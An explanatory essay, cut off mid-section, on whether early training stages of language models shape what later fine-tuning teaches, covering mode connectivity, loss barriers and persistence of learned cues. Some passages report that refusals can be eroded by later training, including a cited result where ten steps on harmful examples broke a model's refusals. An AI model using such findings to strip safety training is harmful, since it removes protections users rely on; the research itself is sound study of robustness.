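# Can one fine-tuning stage shape how a model generalizes from every later stage?

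## Training in stages, and what it would mean for one stage to shape the next

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and developers train it in stages. A stage is one continuous run of training on one dataset or objective, starting from the weights that the previous run produced. Early stages give the model its general knowledge of language and the world. Later ones turn it into an assistant that follows instructions, works through problems and declines some requests. Companies and individuals who build on a released model often add further stages. Whether an early stage can fix, or at least bias, what the model learns from all the later ones is partly a question about how neural networks learn. It also matters in practice, because a developer who teaches a model to refuse harmful requests is often not the last person to train it.

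### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training data. For text, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The loss on that token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

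The gradient of the loss holds one number per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets how far each step moves the model's parameters. Practitioners compute each gradient on a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy but takes far less compute than using the full dataset. Ren (2025) explains this in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on what single training steps do to a network.

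The gradient depends on the weights at which one computes it, so a step on one dataset changes the next step on another. Take datasets A and B, and one small step on each. Write θ for the starting weights, g_A and g_B for the two gradients there, and H_A and H_B for the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. A step on A shifts the weights by −ηg_A. The gradient on B at the new position is roughly g_B − ηH_B g_A, and the two steps together end near

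θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

If B comes first, the last term is η²H_A g_B instead, so training on the same data in the opposite order produces different weights. *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) looked for this difference in language models. With access to both datasets, Sweeney used a simple projection to tell which of two trained models came from which order. This worked in 92% of cases across four models, compared with 50% for guessing. The trace of the order decayed with further training.

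In a literal sense, training is nearly always path-dependent, since the outcome of the same later stage depends on which stages came before it. We need evidence to tell whether this dependence is large enough to change behaviour and whether it lasts through thousands more training steps.

### The usual order of stages

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete training pipeline, with stages in a common order, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage.

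- Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the data, up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text for Olmo 3.
- Midtraining continues on ordinary text or documents, before anyone teaches the model to act as an assistant. Olmo 3 had 100 billion tokens of it, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then a shorter run on long documents.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses.
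- Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one likelier, relative to a frozen reference model.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and strengthens the ones that earn a reward. With "verifiable" rewards a program does the checking, for instance by running the model's code against tests.

The stages differ greatly in length. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, training through the end of the long-document run took about 47 days, and the three assistant stages took about nine. This difference is one reason early training might have a strong, lasting effect on the model.

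Stages can overlap, and their order can vary. The Olmo team put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another family of open models, describes starting reinforcement learning directly from SFT checkpoints and also evaluates a version with DPO after reinforcement learning.

### Three different claims

"Early training shapes later training" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

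One stage shaping the next can mean that a behaviour learned in the first survives the second. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests after SFT, and still refuses 60% after a later round of training on coding data. The behaviour's persistence, meaning the share that remains, is three quarters. High persistence may simply be because the coding data had nothing to do with refusal, so the gradients barely affected it.

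Saying that one stage shapes the next can mean that two models that behave alike after the first stage respond differently to the same later training. Such models have a hidden difference, which current tests don't show but further training reveals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports such a case with refusal. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) reports one with models that fit a body of music text equally well and then forgot it at different rates. Models can have a hidden difference even if both lose most of the behaviour, since one may lose it faster than the other.

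Or it can mean that an earlier stage changes what a model learns from the same later data. This is the most ambitious claim, because it concerns behaviour that the later data do not determine. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example. Copies of one model were midtrained on synthetic documents about dispatchers of trading ships, who maximized profit in one version and obeyed a charter of rules in the other. All copies were then fine-tuned on the same cases, in which profit and the charter favoured the same choice. On new cases where the two motives disagreed, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit copy took the profitable option 92% of the time. The effect was fragile. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit outright, the charter copy mostly chose profit too.

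A sceptic could read even this as plain persistence. Midtraining installed a motive, the ambiguous examples gave no reason to drop it, and all that the later data taught was how to do the task. To separate the readings one would want the same test before the last stage as well as after it. A preference already there in full has merely survived, whereas one that emerges only after the shared fine-tuning is better evidence that the same examples taught the two copies different things. (In practice this is awkward, since a model that can't yet do the task can't show its preference clearly.)

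The distinction affects what a developer should do. If the worry is persistence, retesting the model after each stage will catch it. Hidden differences are harder to catch, because two checkpoints with the same scores may not be equally safe to pass on for further training. Later data will always have gaps, and an early stage could make up for them only if it changes what the model learns from that data.

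### Forking a checkpoint

To test all three, an experimenter can copy one checkpoint into several branches and give each branch a different version of one stage. All the branches then go through the same later stages, and the experimenter compares them before and after each later stage.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) had already used the copy-and-compare idea to isolate the effect of chance. It trained image classifiers for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end on the same data in different random orders. The effect was large if the copying happened at the very start of training and small soon afterwards. A study that forks a checkpoint to examine a training stage has to account for the same noise, so each branch needs several runs with different random seeds.

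Lu and colleagues used the full design. They started with a one-billion-parameter model about 49 billion tokens into pretraining and made six branches. Each branch trained on 500 million tokens from a single source: web text, web text with a different filter, discussion of norms and values, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. All six then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs, with three seeds. Because every branch had the same amount of extra training, extra training alone can't explain a difference between them. Two more branches trained on the same two sources in opposite orders, which separates the effect of the data from the effect of its order.

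Comparing only the finished models can't show whether the last stage affected them differently. Suppose two branches end up refusing 60% and 50% of harmful requests. They may have entered the last stage at 90% and 80% and both lost 30 points, in which case the last stage affected them equally and the whole gap comes from a higher starting point. Or both may have entered at 80%, and one lost 20 points while the other lost 30. Lu and colleagues therefore measure refusal erosion, the refusal rate before a stage minus the rate after it.

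Erosion can be misleading when the branches start with different refusal rates. A fall from 90% to 60% is a larger erosion than a fall from 60% to 40%, but two thirds of the refusals persist in both cases. Matching the branches' refusal rates before the shared stage removes the need to choose between the measures.

A branch might also keep more of its old behaviour simply because it learned less of the new task. To account for this, Feng and colleagues run the last stage at many learning rates and compare how much old behaviour each branch keeps at each level of skill on the new task.

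How closely a later stage can be matched across branches depends on the training method. In SFT, the branches train on the same text. In DPO, they train on the same pairs, but the frozen reference model is usually each branch's own SFT checkpoint, so the objectives differ slightly. In reinforcement learning, the experimenter can fix the prompts and the reward but not the answers, because each branch generates its own.

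### Three routes from one stage to the next

An early stage could affect a later one by changing which errors are left to correct, since a model learns little from examples it already gets right. It could also change the features and sensitivities that later gradients depend on, and therefore how far what the model learns from one example spreads to others. If the model generates its own training text, the early stage could also change the data used in the later one.

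Ren's analysis of a single gradient step separates errors from sensitivities. It expresses how much a step on one example moves the model's prediction on another as a product of three factors. The first is the error, or the gap between the model's current output and the target. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.98, the gap on that token is 0.02; at 0.10 the gap is 0.90, and the push is 45 times as strong. The second is the sensitivity, which measures how similar the two examples are to the network at its current weights. The third only accounts for converting raw scores into probabilities. Two models with the same errors can differ in sensitivity, so a step on a question about fraud may move the answers to questions about weapons in one model and hardly move them in the other. Ordinary tests record outputs, so they can miss this difference until further training changes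 those outputs.

One stage can shape the next by changing the data it learns from. This is easiest to see in the reinforcement learning used in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm scores each answer against the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, none differs from the average and the reward provides no signal. So if an earlier stage takes the model from never solving a problem to sometimes solving it, the reinforcement learning stage can then learn from that prompt.

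Acikgoz and colleagues also found that a stage that improves a model can spoil the next one. They used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model grades every token. During this stage, the average accuracy of a student previously trained with reinforcement learning fell from 38.5% to 28.4% on mathematics and science tests. Students given a short SFT warm-up started lower but improved steadily under the same teacher. The two kinds of student differed in both their weights and the answers they wrote, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the weights.

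*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) provides cleaner evidence on that point. It found that reinforcement learning made models forget less than SFT did, and traced the advantage to training on the model's own current outputs. Removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point usually made little difference. SFT also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT when the model wrote new answers to train on at the start of each pass through the data.

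### The loss landscape, and two meanings of "basin"

Researchers often describe training in stages as movement across a loss landscape, where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Training moves the weights downhill. In this picture, an early stage matters because it determines the valley, or basin, in which later stages begin. People sometimes conclude that the model is then stuck in that basin.

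"Basin" has two technical meanings, and neither implies that later training must stay inside one. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) say that the literature often uses the word loosely. They test whether two trained models share a basin by moving in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's and checking whether performance drops along the way. It did not drop between image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but it did between models trained from random weights. Their formal definition requires nearly constant loss inside a region and higher loss just outside it. This describes the region's shape under one loss, but a new training stage brings new data and so a new loss, which may fall where the old one rose.

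Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, use "basin" differently, for the range of random noise that can be added to a single model's weights before its benchmark scores, until then almost unchanged, collapse. This flatness depends partly on the measure. It appears when each answer is marked right or wrong, but scores change smoothly when they are based on the model's probabilities instead. More importantly, random directions are a poor guide to the direction that training takes. In the worst direction, a very small change to the weights destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning falls between the random and worst cases, depending on the data. For one seven-billion-parameter model, ten steps on harmful examples broke its refusals while its mathematics and coding scores held up.

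## Do fine-tuned models stay near the model they started from?

Fine-tuned models usually stay near the model they started from, as long as the fine-tuning is short and gentle compared with pretraining. Most of the evidence comes from research on mode connectivity, the study of low-loss paths between networks that have been trained to a low loss ("modes"). The classic experiments, from 2018 to 2020, used image classifiers. Tests on large language models are recent and less complete.

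### Curved paths between separately trained networks

Two copies of a network trained from different random starting weights usually work about equally well, but a network made by averaging their weights is usually useless. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, tried this with an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The averaged network had a test error of 90%, no better than guessing.

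Garipov and colleagues also found a path between two trained networks that avoids the high loss on the straight line between them, so the two solutions don't sit in separate valleys. They kept the networks fixed as endpoints and joined them with two straight segments that met at a movable bend. At each step, they picked a random point on the path, computed the loss of the network there, and moved the bend to reduce that loss. After enough steps, loss and test error were almost constant along the whole path.

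Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently reached the same conclusion using paths through a chain of many points instead of paths with a single bend. They trained ten copies of each network and searched for paths between them. In the deep networks, test error along the paths rose by no more than 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. The rises were smaller in deeper and wider networks.

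Two groups found these low-loss paths with different methods, which matters because Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) report in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* that the code released for the one-bend method contains an error and that the method doesn't always give a valid path. They also extended the finding to two other kinds of model: a small diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and NanoCLIP, which matches images to captions. They moved one trained network towards another a few layers at a time, retraining briefly after each move to bring the loss back down. Training loss stayed below 0.04 for the diffusion model and below 0.09 for NanoCLIP. The older chain method failed on NanoCLIP, with a loss that reached 6.69. So low-loss paths exist in these models too, but the two searches took 59 and 77 hours of computing.

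The networks at the ends of these paths shared only their architecture and training data. If curves join even those networks, we would learn nothing about the starting point two fine-tuned models share by finding a curve between them, so we need a stricter test.

### The straight-line test

The stricter version allows only a straight line. Take two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, and mix them in proportions set by a number α between 0 and 1:

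θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along this line, above the weighted average of the two models' own losses:

barrier = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B) ]

Suppose the two models have losses of 0.30 and 0.34, and the half-and-half mixture has a loss of 0.58. The average of the two models' losses is 0.32, so the mixture's loss is 0.26 higher. If no other mixture exceeds its own weighted average by more than that, the barrier is 0.26. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is about zero.

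Papers differ in what they subtract. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) subtracts the weighted average, as above. Frankle and colleagues subtract the plain average of the two endpoints at every α, and they measure classification error instead of loss. The choice of average makes no difference if the endpoints are equally good. But suppose the losses are 0.30 and 0.90 and the loss rises linearly from one to the other. The weighted average gives a barrier of zero, while the plain average gives 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, even though there is no hump. The choice matters when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, since the two can have very different losses on the test data.

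### When a training run settles into one region

Frankle and colleagues measured how early a training run settles on its outcome. They copied a partly trained network and finished training both copies, varying only the random order of the remaining data. They counted the finished copies as connected if error rose by less than two percentage points along the straight line between their weights.

When the copies were trained separately from the start, beginning with identical random weights, error rose to the level of guessing partway between their weights in every network except the smallest. This rise disappeared if the copies shared the early part of training before splitting. On CIFAR-10, they had to share the first 1.5% of training for one network and 3% for another. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, they had to share 16% and 20%.

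Copies forked later have less time to drift apart. To check whether this explained the results, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of both CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the fork, restarting the learning rate schedule from the beginning. The results were the same, so the difference between early and late forks came from the state of the network at the fork.

At that point, one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers still got about 25% of test images wrong, compared with 8.3% at the end of training. Its two copies finished more than half as far apart as the network moves over the whole of training, so two models can be linearly connected without being close together.

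Fine-tuning copies of a released model is like forking it at the end of pretraining, so one would expect the copies to be connected. The analogy is imperfect because Frankle's copies kept training on the same data, while fine-tuning switches to new data.

### Pretrained starts and random starts

Neyshabur and colleagues compared pretrained and random starting weights directly. They took an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on chest x-rays, and separately on photographs, clip art and quick sketches of everyday objects. They also trained the same architecture on each dataset from random weights. There were barriers between the models trained from scratch but none between the fine-tuned ones. The barriers were only slightly lower when both scratch models began from the same random weights, so a shared start is not enough unless those weights have already been trained.

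They also fine-tuned copies on different datasets and mixed those, and there was still no barrier. When they mixed a model fine-tuned on clip art with one fine-tuned on photographs, performance was even better in the middle. This is their most relevant result for training in stages, because it shows copies of one model learning different things without leaving a common region.

The fine-tuned models were also closer together in weight space than models trained from scratch, though how much closer depended on the data. For clip art, two fine-tuned models were 178 apart, while two models trained from scratch were 822 apart. (The units are meaningful only for comparison.) Each fine-tuned model was about 157 from the pretrained weights. For x-rays, the difference was much smaller, with fine-tuned models 200 apart and models trained from scratch 255 apart.

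Neyshabur and colleagues compared features using a similarity score that is 1 when two layers represent the data in the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. On x-rays, two fine-tuned models scored 0.82 in an early layer, and two models trained from scratch scored 0.01. In the last group of layers, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04. The fine-tuned models therefore had largely the same early features and mostly different late ones, with no barrier between the two models.

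The evidence that fine-tuned models share mistakes is mixed. On x-rays, mistakes overlapped more between pairs of fine-tuned models than between pairs trained from scratch, for all five diagnoses. On clip art, the fine-tuned pairs had fewer images that one model got right and the other got wrong (1,203 against 1,631), but they also made far fewer mistakes. Among images that at least one model got wrong, the fine-tuned pairs disagreed slightly more often, at 28% against 23%.

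### Barriers that come from the order of neurons

Some barriers between separately trained networks exist only because their hidden neurons are in different orders. The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing the function it computes.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them, meaning that error rises along the straight line between their weights. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two neurons. One has an incoming weight of 1 and outputs x when x is positive. The other has an incoming weight of −1 and outputs −x when x is negative. Each outputs zero otherwise. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1, but the network still computes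 the absolute value exactly. Halfway between the two versions, both incoming weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every x.

Draxler and colleagues use a similar swap of two neurons to suggest why curved paths exist. If the network has a spare neuron, the spare can take over the first neuron's role while the first changes to take on the second's, and the output can stay the same throughout. Larger networks have more spare neurons, which fits the finding that their humps are lower.

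If neuron order were the only cause of the barrier, reordering one network's neurons to match the other's would remove it. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) discusses a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that this works for nearly all the solutions ordinary training finds, if the networks are wide enough. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) provided some of the best evidence for the conjecture by joining large image classifiers with no barrier, after minutes or less of matching. A barrier remained between narrow networks. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in simplified networks that only multiply matrices, reordering can connect perfect solutions that no path joined before.

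Reordering alone does little to lower the barrier between transformers, the architecture behind language models. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tried to connect separately trained language models from the Pythia family. For the one-billion-parameter size, the barrier was 4.60 before alignment and 4.75 after the two models were aligned by the similarity of their weights. But a transformer's weights can also be changed in other ways without changing what the model computes, such as by reordering the attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the text) or rotating the internal coordinates that all the layers share. Li and Shen adjusted the continuous changes, such as the rotations, by gradient descent on the loss along the line between the models, and the barrier fell to 0.23. It stayed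 much higher for OLMo-7B, another open model.

So a barrier between two models doesn't prove that they compute different things. This is mostly not a problem when models branch from one checkpoint, because fine-tuning keeps the neurons in the same order. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, checked this in a small Qwen model. In one layer, the neuron weights pointed in almost the same direction before and after fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of about 1.000. After a random reordering that left the function unchanged, the similarity was 0.002.

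### How far the results hold for large language models

People who merge language models generally assume that the results from image models also hold for language models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls starting from the same pretrained model the most important factor behind strong connectivity. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives two reasons to expect such connectivity: fine-tuned models share nearly all of their training history, and large models have more parameters than they need. It adds that these reasons don't guarantee connectivity for any particular pair. Copies of BERT, an early language model, have ended up in separate basins after fine-tuning on the same task.

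In one of the more direct checks, Wang compared eight base models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-following versions. Nearly every array of weights differed, but only slightly. The change ranged from 0.6% of the size of the original weights for Mistral-7B to 15.6% for Llama-3.2-1B. Wang then mixed the weights of base and instruct versions and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. For four models, the loss fell smoothly by 0.04 to 0.09 from the instruct version to the base version, with no hump in between. For Llama-3.2-1B, it rose by 2.68.

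For coding and mathematics models built from the same Qwen base, the loss rose far more, by 6.7 to 7.8, along the line back to the base weights. These models had gone through continued pretraining, a long further training run on specialised text.

The failures are hard to interpret. A rise of 7 in loss means giving the correct next token about a thousandth of the probability, and a real Qwen base model isn't that much worse at Wikipedia text than the coding model fine-tuned from it. Wang probably mixed only the transformer's main blocks and left the input and output parts at their fine-tuned values, so the "base" end would be a hybrid of mismatched parts. The paper's discussion also describes a loss test along such paths as future work, although an earlier section reports one. The smooth results are easier to trust than the failures because a mismatch would tend to add a hump in the loss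 rather than hide one, but someone should repeat the test, mixing all the weights.

The distances between the models' weights don't depend on that test, and they support the same conclusion. The instruct models' weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with those of their base models. The coding and mathematics models also started from the base weights, but their similarity to those weights was between 0.53 and 0.75.

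The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may also matter. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in narrow networks two optimizers can reach regions separated by a loss barrier. Its language-model experiments used models of only about 30 to 50 million parameters, so it is unclear how much of this holds at full scale.

### From "same basin" to "constrained"

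When two fine-tuned models share a basin, we learn only that two ordinary runs didn't go far enough to separate, not that pretraining or an early fine-tuning stage holds a model in place. People chose the length and learning rate of those runs because those settings worked. At a learning rate five times higher, Neyshabur and colleagues' fine-tuning failed to converge on x-rays and did clearly worse on sketches. They report no barrier test for those runs, so we don't know whether the models had left the basin.

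The best evidence that a region keeps a model inside it is the control experiment by Frankle and colleagues, where even a full-length run at the original learning rates didn't separate copies trained from the same checkpoint. I would give this some weight, but the data never changed, and the test compared the copies with each other, not with that checkpoint. Both could have moved far from it together.

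A barrier describes only the straight line between two models, and the curved paths show that there is often a low-loss route around it. The loss landscape therefore doesn't rule out training along such a route. But the curved paths were found by deliberate search, so they don't show that ordinary training would follow one.

Longer training seems to move models further from their starting point. The Qwen coding and mathematics models started from the same place as the instruct models but ended much further from it, and the obvious difference is their long extra training on specialised text. Wang didn't control for data or learning rate, so the length of training may not be the only cause. Instruction tuning can also change a model a lot, and the size of the change depends heavily on the recipe. The first two-billion-parameter Gemma model changed by 61% of the size of its weights between its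 base and instruct versions, while its successor changed by about 5%.

A model's behaviour can also change a lot while the model stays in a basin. Frankle and colleagues counted the images that their pairs of copies classified differently. For the full networks, the number was about the same with or without a barrier between the copies. Garipov and colleagues found that a network partway along a low-loss path made predictions different enough from those of the network at the end that combining the two worked as well as combining two separately trained networks. Yao and colleagues generated images with 41 versions of their diffusion model, taken from along the path. The images from the middle were generally worse, although the training loss had hardly changed.

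Loss is an average over a dataset, so a model can change a great deal while its loss barely changes. On Wang's smooth paths, for example, one end is a model trained to follow instructions, and the other has the weights of a model that only continues text, except in the parts Wang left unmixed. Their loss on Wikipedia text differs by less than 0.1. A developer can't use a curve like that to determine whether a model will still refuse harmful requests after more training.

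## Does the basin a model is in decide how it generalizes?

A barrier between two models could be a sign that they solve the same task in different ways. If so, knowing a model's basin would help a developer predict how it behaves on inputs unlike its training data, which an ordinary test score doesn't measure. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on text and image classifiers. In the text experiments, models in the same basin tended to use the same strategy on some tasks, but the models diverged entirely within a single fine-tuning stage. The image experiments come closer to showing that an early stage limits a later one, but only in small networks with a shortcut planted in the data.

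### A hundred copies of BERT

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the output layer, the small part that turns BERT's features into a label.

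The training data, MNLI, consist of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. For example, "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model can get many pairs right by checking whether the two sentences share their main words, but this shortcut gives the same answer for both examples.

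HANS is a test set of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts fail. Juneja and colleagues looked mainly at pairs in which the two sentences share their words but the first doesn't imply the second. A model that relies entirely on shared words gets all of these wrong, while random guessing gets about half of them right.

The copies all scored about 84% on MNLI but differed widely on HANS. Juneja and colleagues took the five best and five worst copies on the shared-word pairs and mixed their weights two at a time. The loss on MNLI stayed low between two good copies and between two bad ones, but it usually rose to form a barrier between a good copy and a bad one. This was surprising because Neyshabur and colleagues had found no barriers between image models fine-tuned from the same weights.

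### The convexity gap

The ordinary barrier can miss a hump in the loss between two models. Suppose both models have a loss of 0.60, and along the line between them the loss falls to 0.40, rises to 0.55 at the midpoint, falls to 0.40 again and returns to 0.60. The barrier is zero because no point on the line has a higher loss than the endpoints, even though there is a hump between the two dips.

Juneja and colleagues therefore measured the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any segment of the line:

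convexity gap = max over β, γ in [0, 1] of barrier( θ(β), θ(γ) )

Here θ(β) and θ(γ) are two mixtures of the original models. In the example, the loss is 0.40 at both dips and 0.55 midway between them, so the convexity gap is 0.15.

They computed this gap for every pair of copies, using 512 MNLI validation examples, and used a clustering algorithm to group the copies by these gaps. It found a cluster of 88 copies and a cluster of 12. On the shared-word pairs from HANS, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. The best of the 12 scored only about 16%. On MNLI, the averages were 84.4% and 83.9%.

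The larger cluster did worse on a different part of HANS, where the second sentence is a complete clause from the first. For example, "If the dog barked, the cat ran" doesn't imply "The dog barked". A model has to pick out clauses to make this mistake. Juneja and colleagues concluded that models in the larger cluster used sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Neither strategy is correct, and a score of 30% is still worse than guessing.

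### How closely clusters match strategies

Juneja and colleagues found that cluster membership predicted HANS scores much better than sharpness, which is how much a small change to the weights raises the loss. Sharpness was a poor predictor, so the bad copies probably don't differ from the good ones just by sitting in sharper dips.

The match was weaker on other tasks. They fine-tuned another 100 copies to recognise when two questions mean the same thing, and again found two clusters. On a test with scrambled word order, the clusters had similar average scores, 0.436 and 0.424. The ordinary test separated them more cleanly, relative to the spread within each cluster, so the clusters may reflect how well a copy learned the task more than which strategy it used. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of 48 copies was cut off from the rest. It was also the best at judging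 sentences from unfamiliar sources, but one copy is very little evidence.

The plain distance between two copies' weights predicted behaviour about as well as the convexity gap did. As Juneja and colleagues point out, this distance may be what affects behaviour, and the barrier may be a by-product.

Changing the model or the training procedure also weakened the pattern. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies had barriers of similar size but no clear clusters, and they did better on HANS. For BERT, the clusters mostly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the output layer alone before training the whole network. That makes sense if the runs diverge in the first few steps, while the output layer is still random and passes arbitrary gradients to the rest of the model.

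Models in the same basin can also generalize differently. When Juneja and colleagues mixed two bad copies, the mixture had a much lower loss on HANS than either copy, though not always a higher accuracy. They also found a curved path from a good copy to a bad one along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant but the HANS loss peaked partway.

### Do runs become trapped?

To test whether copies in the smaller, weaker cluster just needed more training, Juneja and colleagues followed the question-matching copies at three points during fine-tuning. Copies near the edge of the weaker cluster sometimes drifted towards the stronger one. Copies deep inside either cluster moved closer to its centre as training went on, which the researchers take as evidence that basins trap training runs.

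I'm inclined to read this result more cautiously. BERT's standard recipe lowers the learning rate towards zero, so any run will change little near the end. The data also stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't show what a new stage, with its new loss, would do.

There is still something to explain, since low-loss curves lead out of these basins and training rarely seems to follow them. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, suggest that noise in the gradient steps pushes the model back. Picture a valley with a flat floor whose walls get steeper further along. Near the floor, the loss is roughly

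loss = ½ g(y) x²

where y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from the floor, and g(y) is how steep the walls are. Because each step uses a random batch, the model keeps bouncing off the floor and up the walls. Where the walls steepen, those bounces also push it back along the valley. On average, it moves as if the flat floor had a height proportional to T ln g(y), where T is the noise level. T grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size.

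Di Carlo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and found that the walls did steepen towards the middle of the low-loss paths. They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them, forcing every step to stay on the path. The networks slid back to the nearest end, faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. Without the constraint, networks left the path in other directions. So noise can explain why a run doesn't cross to another solution along one of these paths, but these results don't show that the run is trapped.

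### Networks that rely on different cues

BERT's shortcuts came from the data and the random seed, but in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) added a shortcut deliberately. They put a small box in CIFAR-10 photographs and made its position depend on the class, so a network could classify an image from the box's position alone. Networks tend to learn the easiest cue that works, and a box is much easier to detect than a horse.

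They call a network invariant to a change if making that change to the images doesn't raise its loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes. Suppose one network classifies images by the box and another by the object. Both may label every training image correctly, but moving the box at random raises only the first network's loss, so they are mechanistically dissimilar. This definition concerns behaviour and covers only the changes someone thought to test, and two networks could satisfy it with quite different internal computations.

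Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two low-loss networks can't be linearly connected, even after reordering neurons and allowing for other symmetries, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, says that two models with no loss barrier between them don't necessarily use the same mechanisms.

The support for the conjecture is mainly experimental. Lubana and colleagues prove a form of the converse for networks with one hidden layer. If two such networks rely on cues of different complexity, no reordering of neurons can connect them linearly. They also argue, less rigorously, that two networks can be connected if their neurons switch on for the same inputs.

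In their experiments, a loss barrier lay on the straight line between networks trained with the box and networks trained without it, even after reordering. A quadratic path, which bends through one specially trained middle point, connected them without a barrier. Responses to moved or missing boxes changed along this path. A low-loss path from relying on the false cue to relying on the true one therefore exists, but fine-tuning may not follow it.

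### Clean data can leave a false cue in place

To test this, Lubana and colleagues took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them for 100 passes through photographs without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned networks stayed linearly connected to the originals and still relied on the box when it was put back. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks stopped using the box.

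The exception was when the box revealed the class in every pretraining image. Those networks had learned nothing about the objects, so they had to learn a new mechanism from the clean photographs, and a barrier appeared even at small learning rates.

Unsurprisingly, the false cue usually survived. A clean photograph has no box, so relying on boxes never causes a mistake, and the gradient puts little pressure on the model to stop relying on them.

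The final result also depends on earlier training. Lubana and colleagues trained a fresh network on 2,500 photographs without boxes, and it got 47.5% accuracy whether the box was absent or randomly placed at test time. A network pretrained with boxes and then gently fine-tuned on the same photographs got 75.8% without a box, but only 17.5% with a randomly placed one. After training on the same box-free photographs, the pretrained network still relied on the box, while the fresh one ignored it. The pretrained network was also far better at the task, so the two networks differed in more than their response to the box.

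None of this shows that the basin itself keeps the cue in place. Raising the learning rate moved the network further, created the barrier and removed the cue, so the barrier could just be a sign that the network had changed a lot.

### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues tested the role of the barrier more directly by creating one on purpose. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, starts with the network that relies on the box and keeps a frozen copy of it. Training then combines three losses:

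1. The ordinary classification loss on clean photographs teaches the network the correct classes.
2. The barrier loss mixes the current weights with the frozen ones in random proportions, most often near half and half. It measures the mixture's loss on images with boxes and pushes that loss towards 1. The frozen network's own loss there is close to zero, so this builds a hump between the two.
3. The invariance loss compares the network's features just before the output layer. For each class, it takes the average features for images with boxes and for clean images, and pulls the two averages together.

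In symbols, with K classes:

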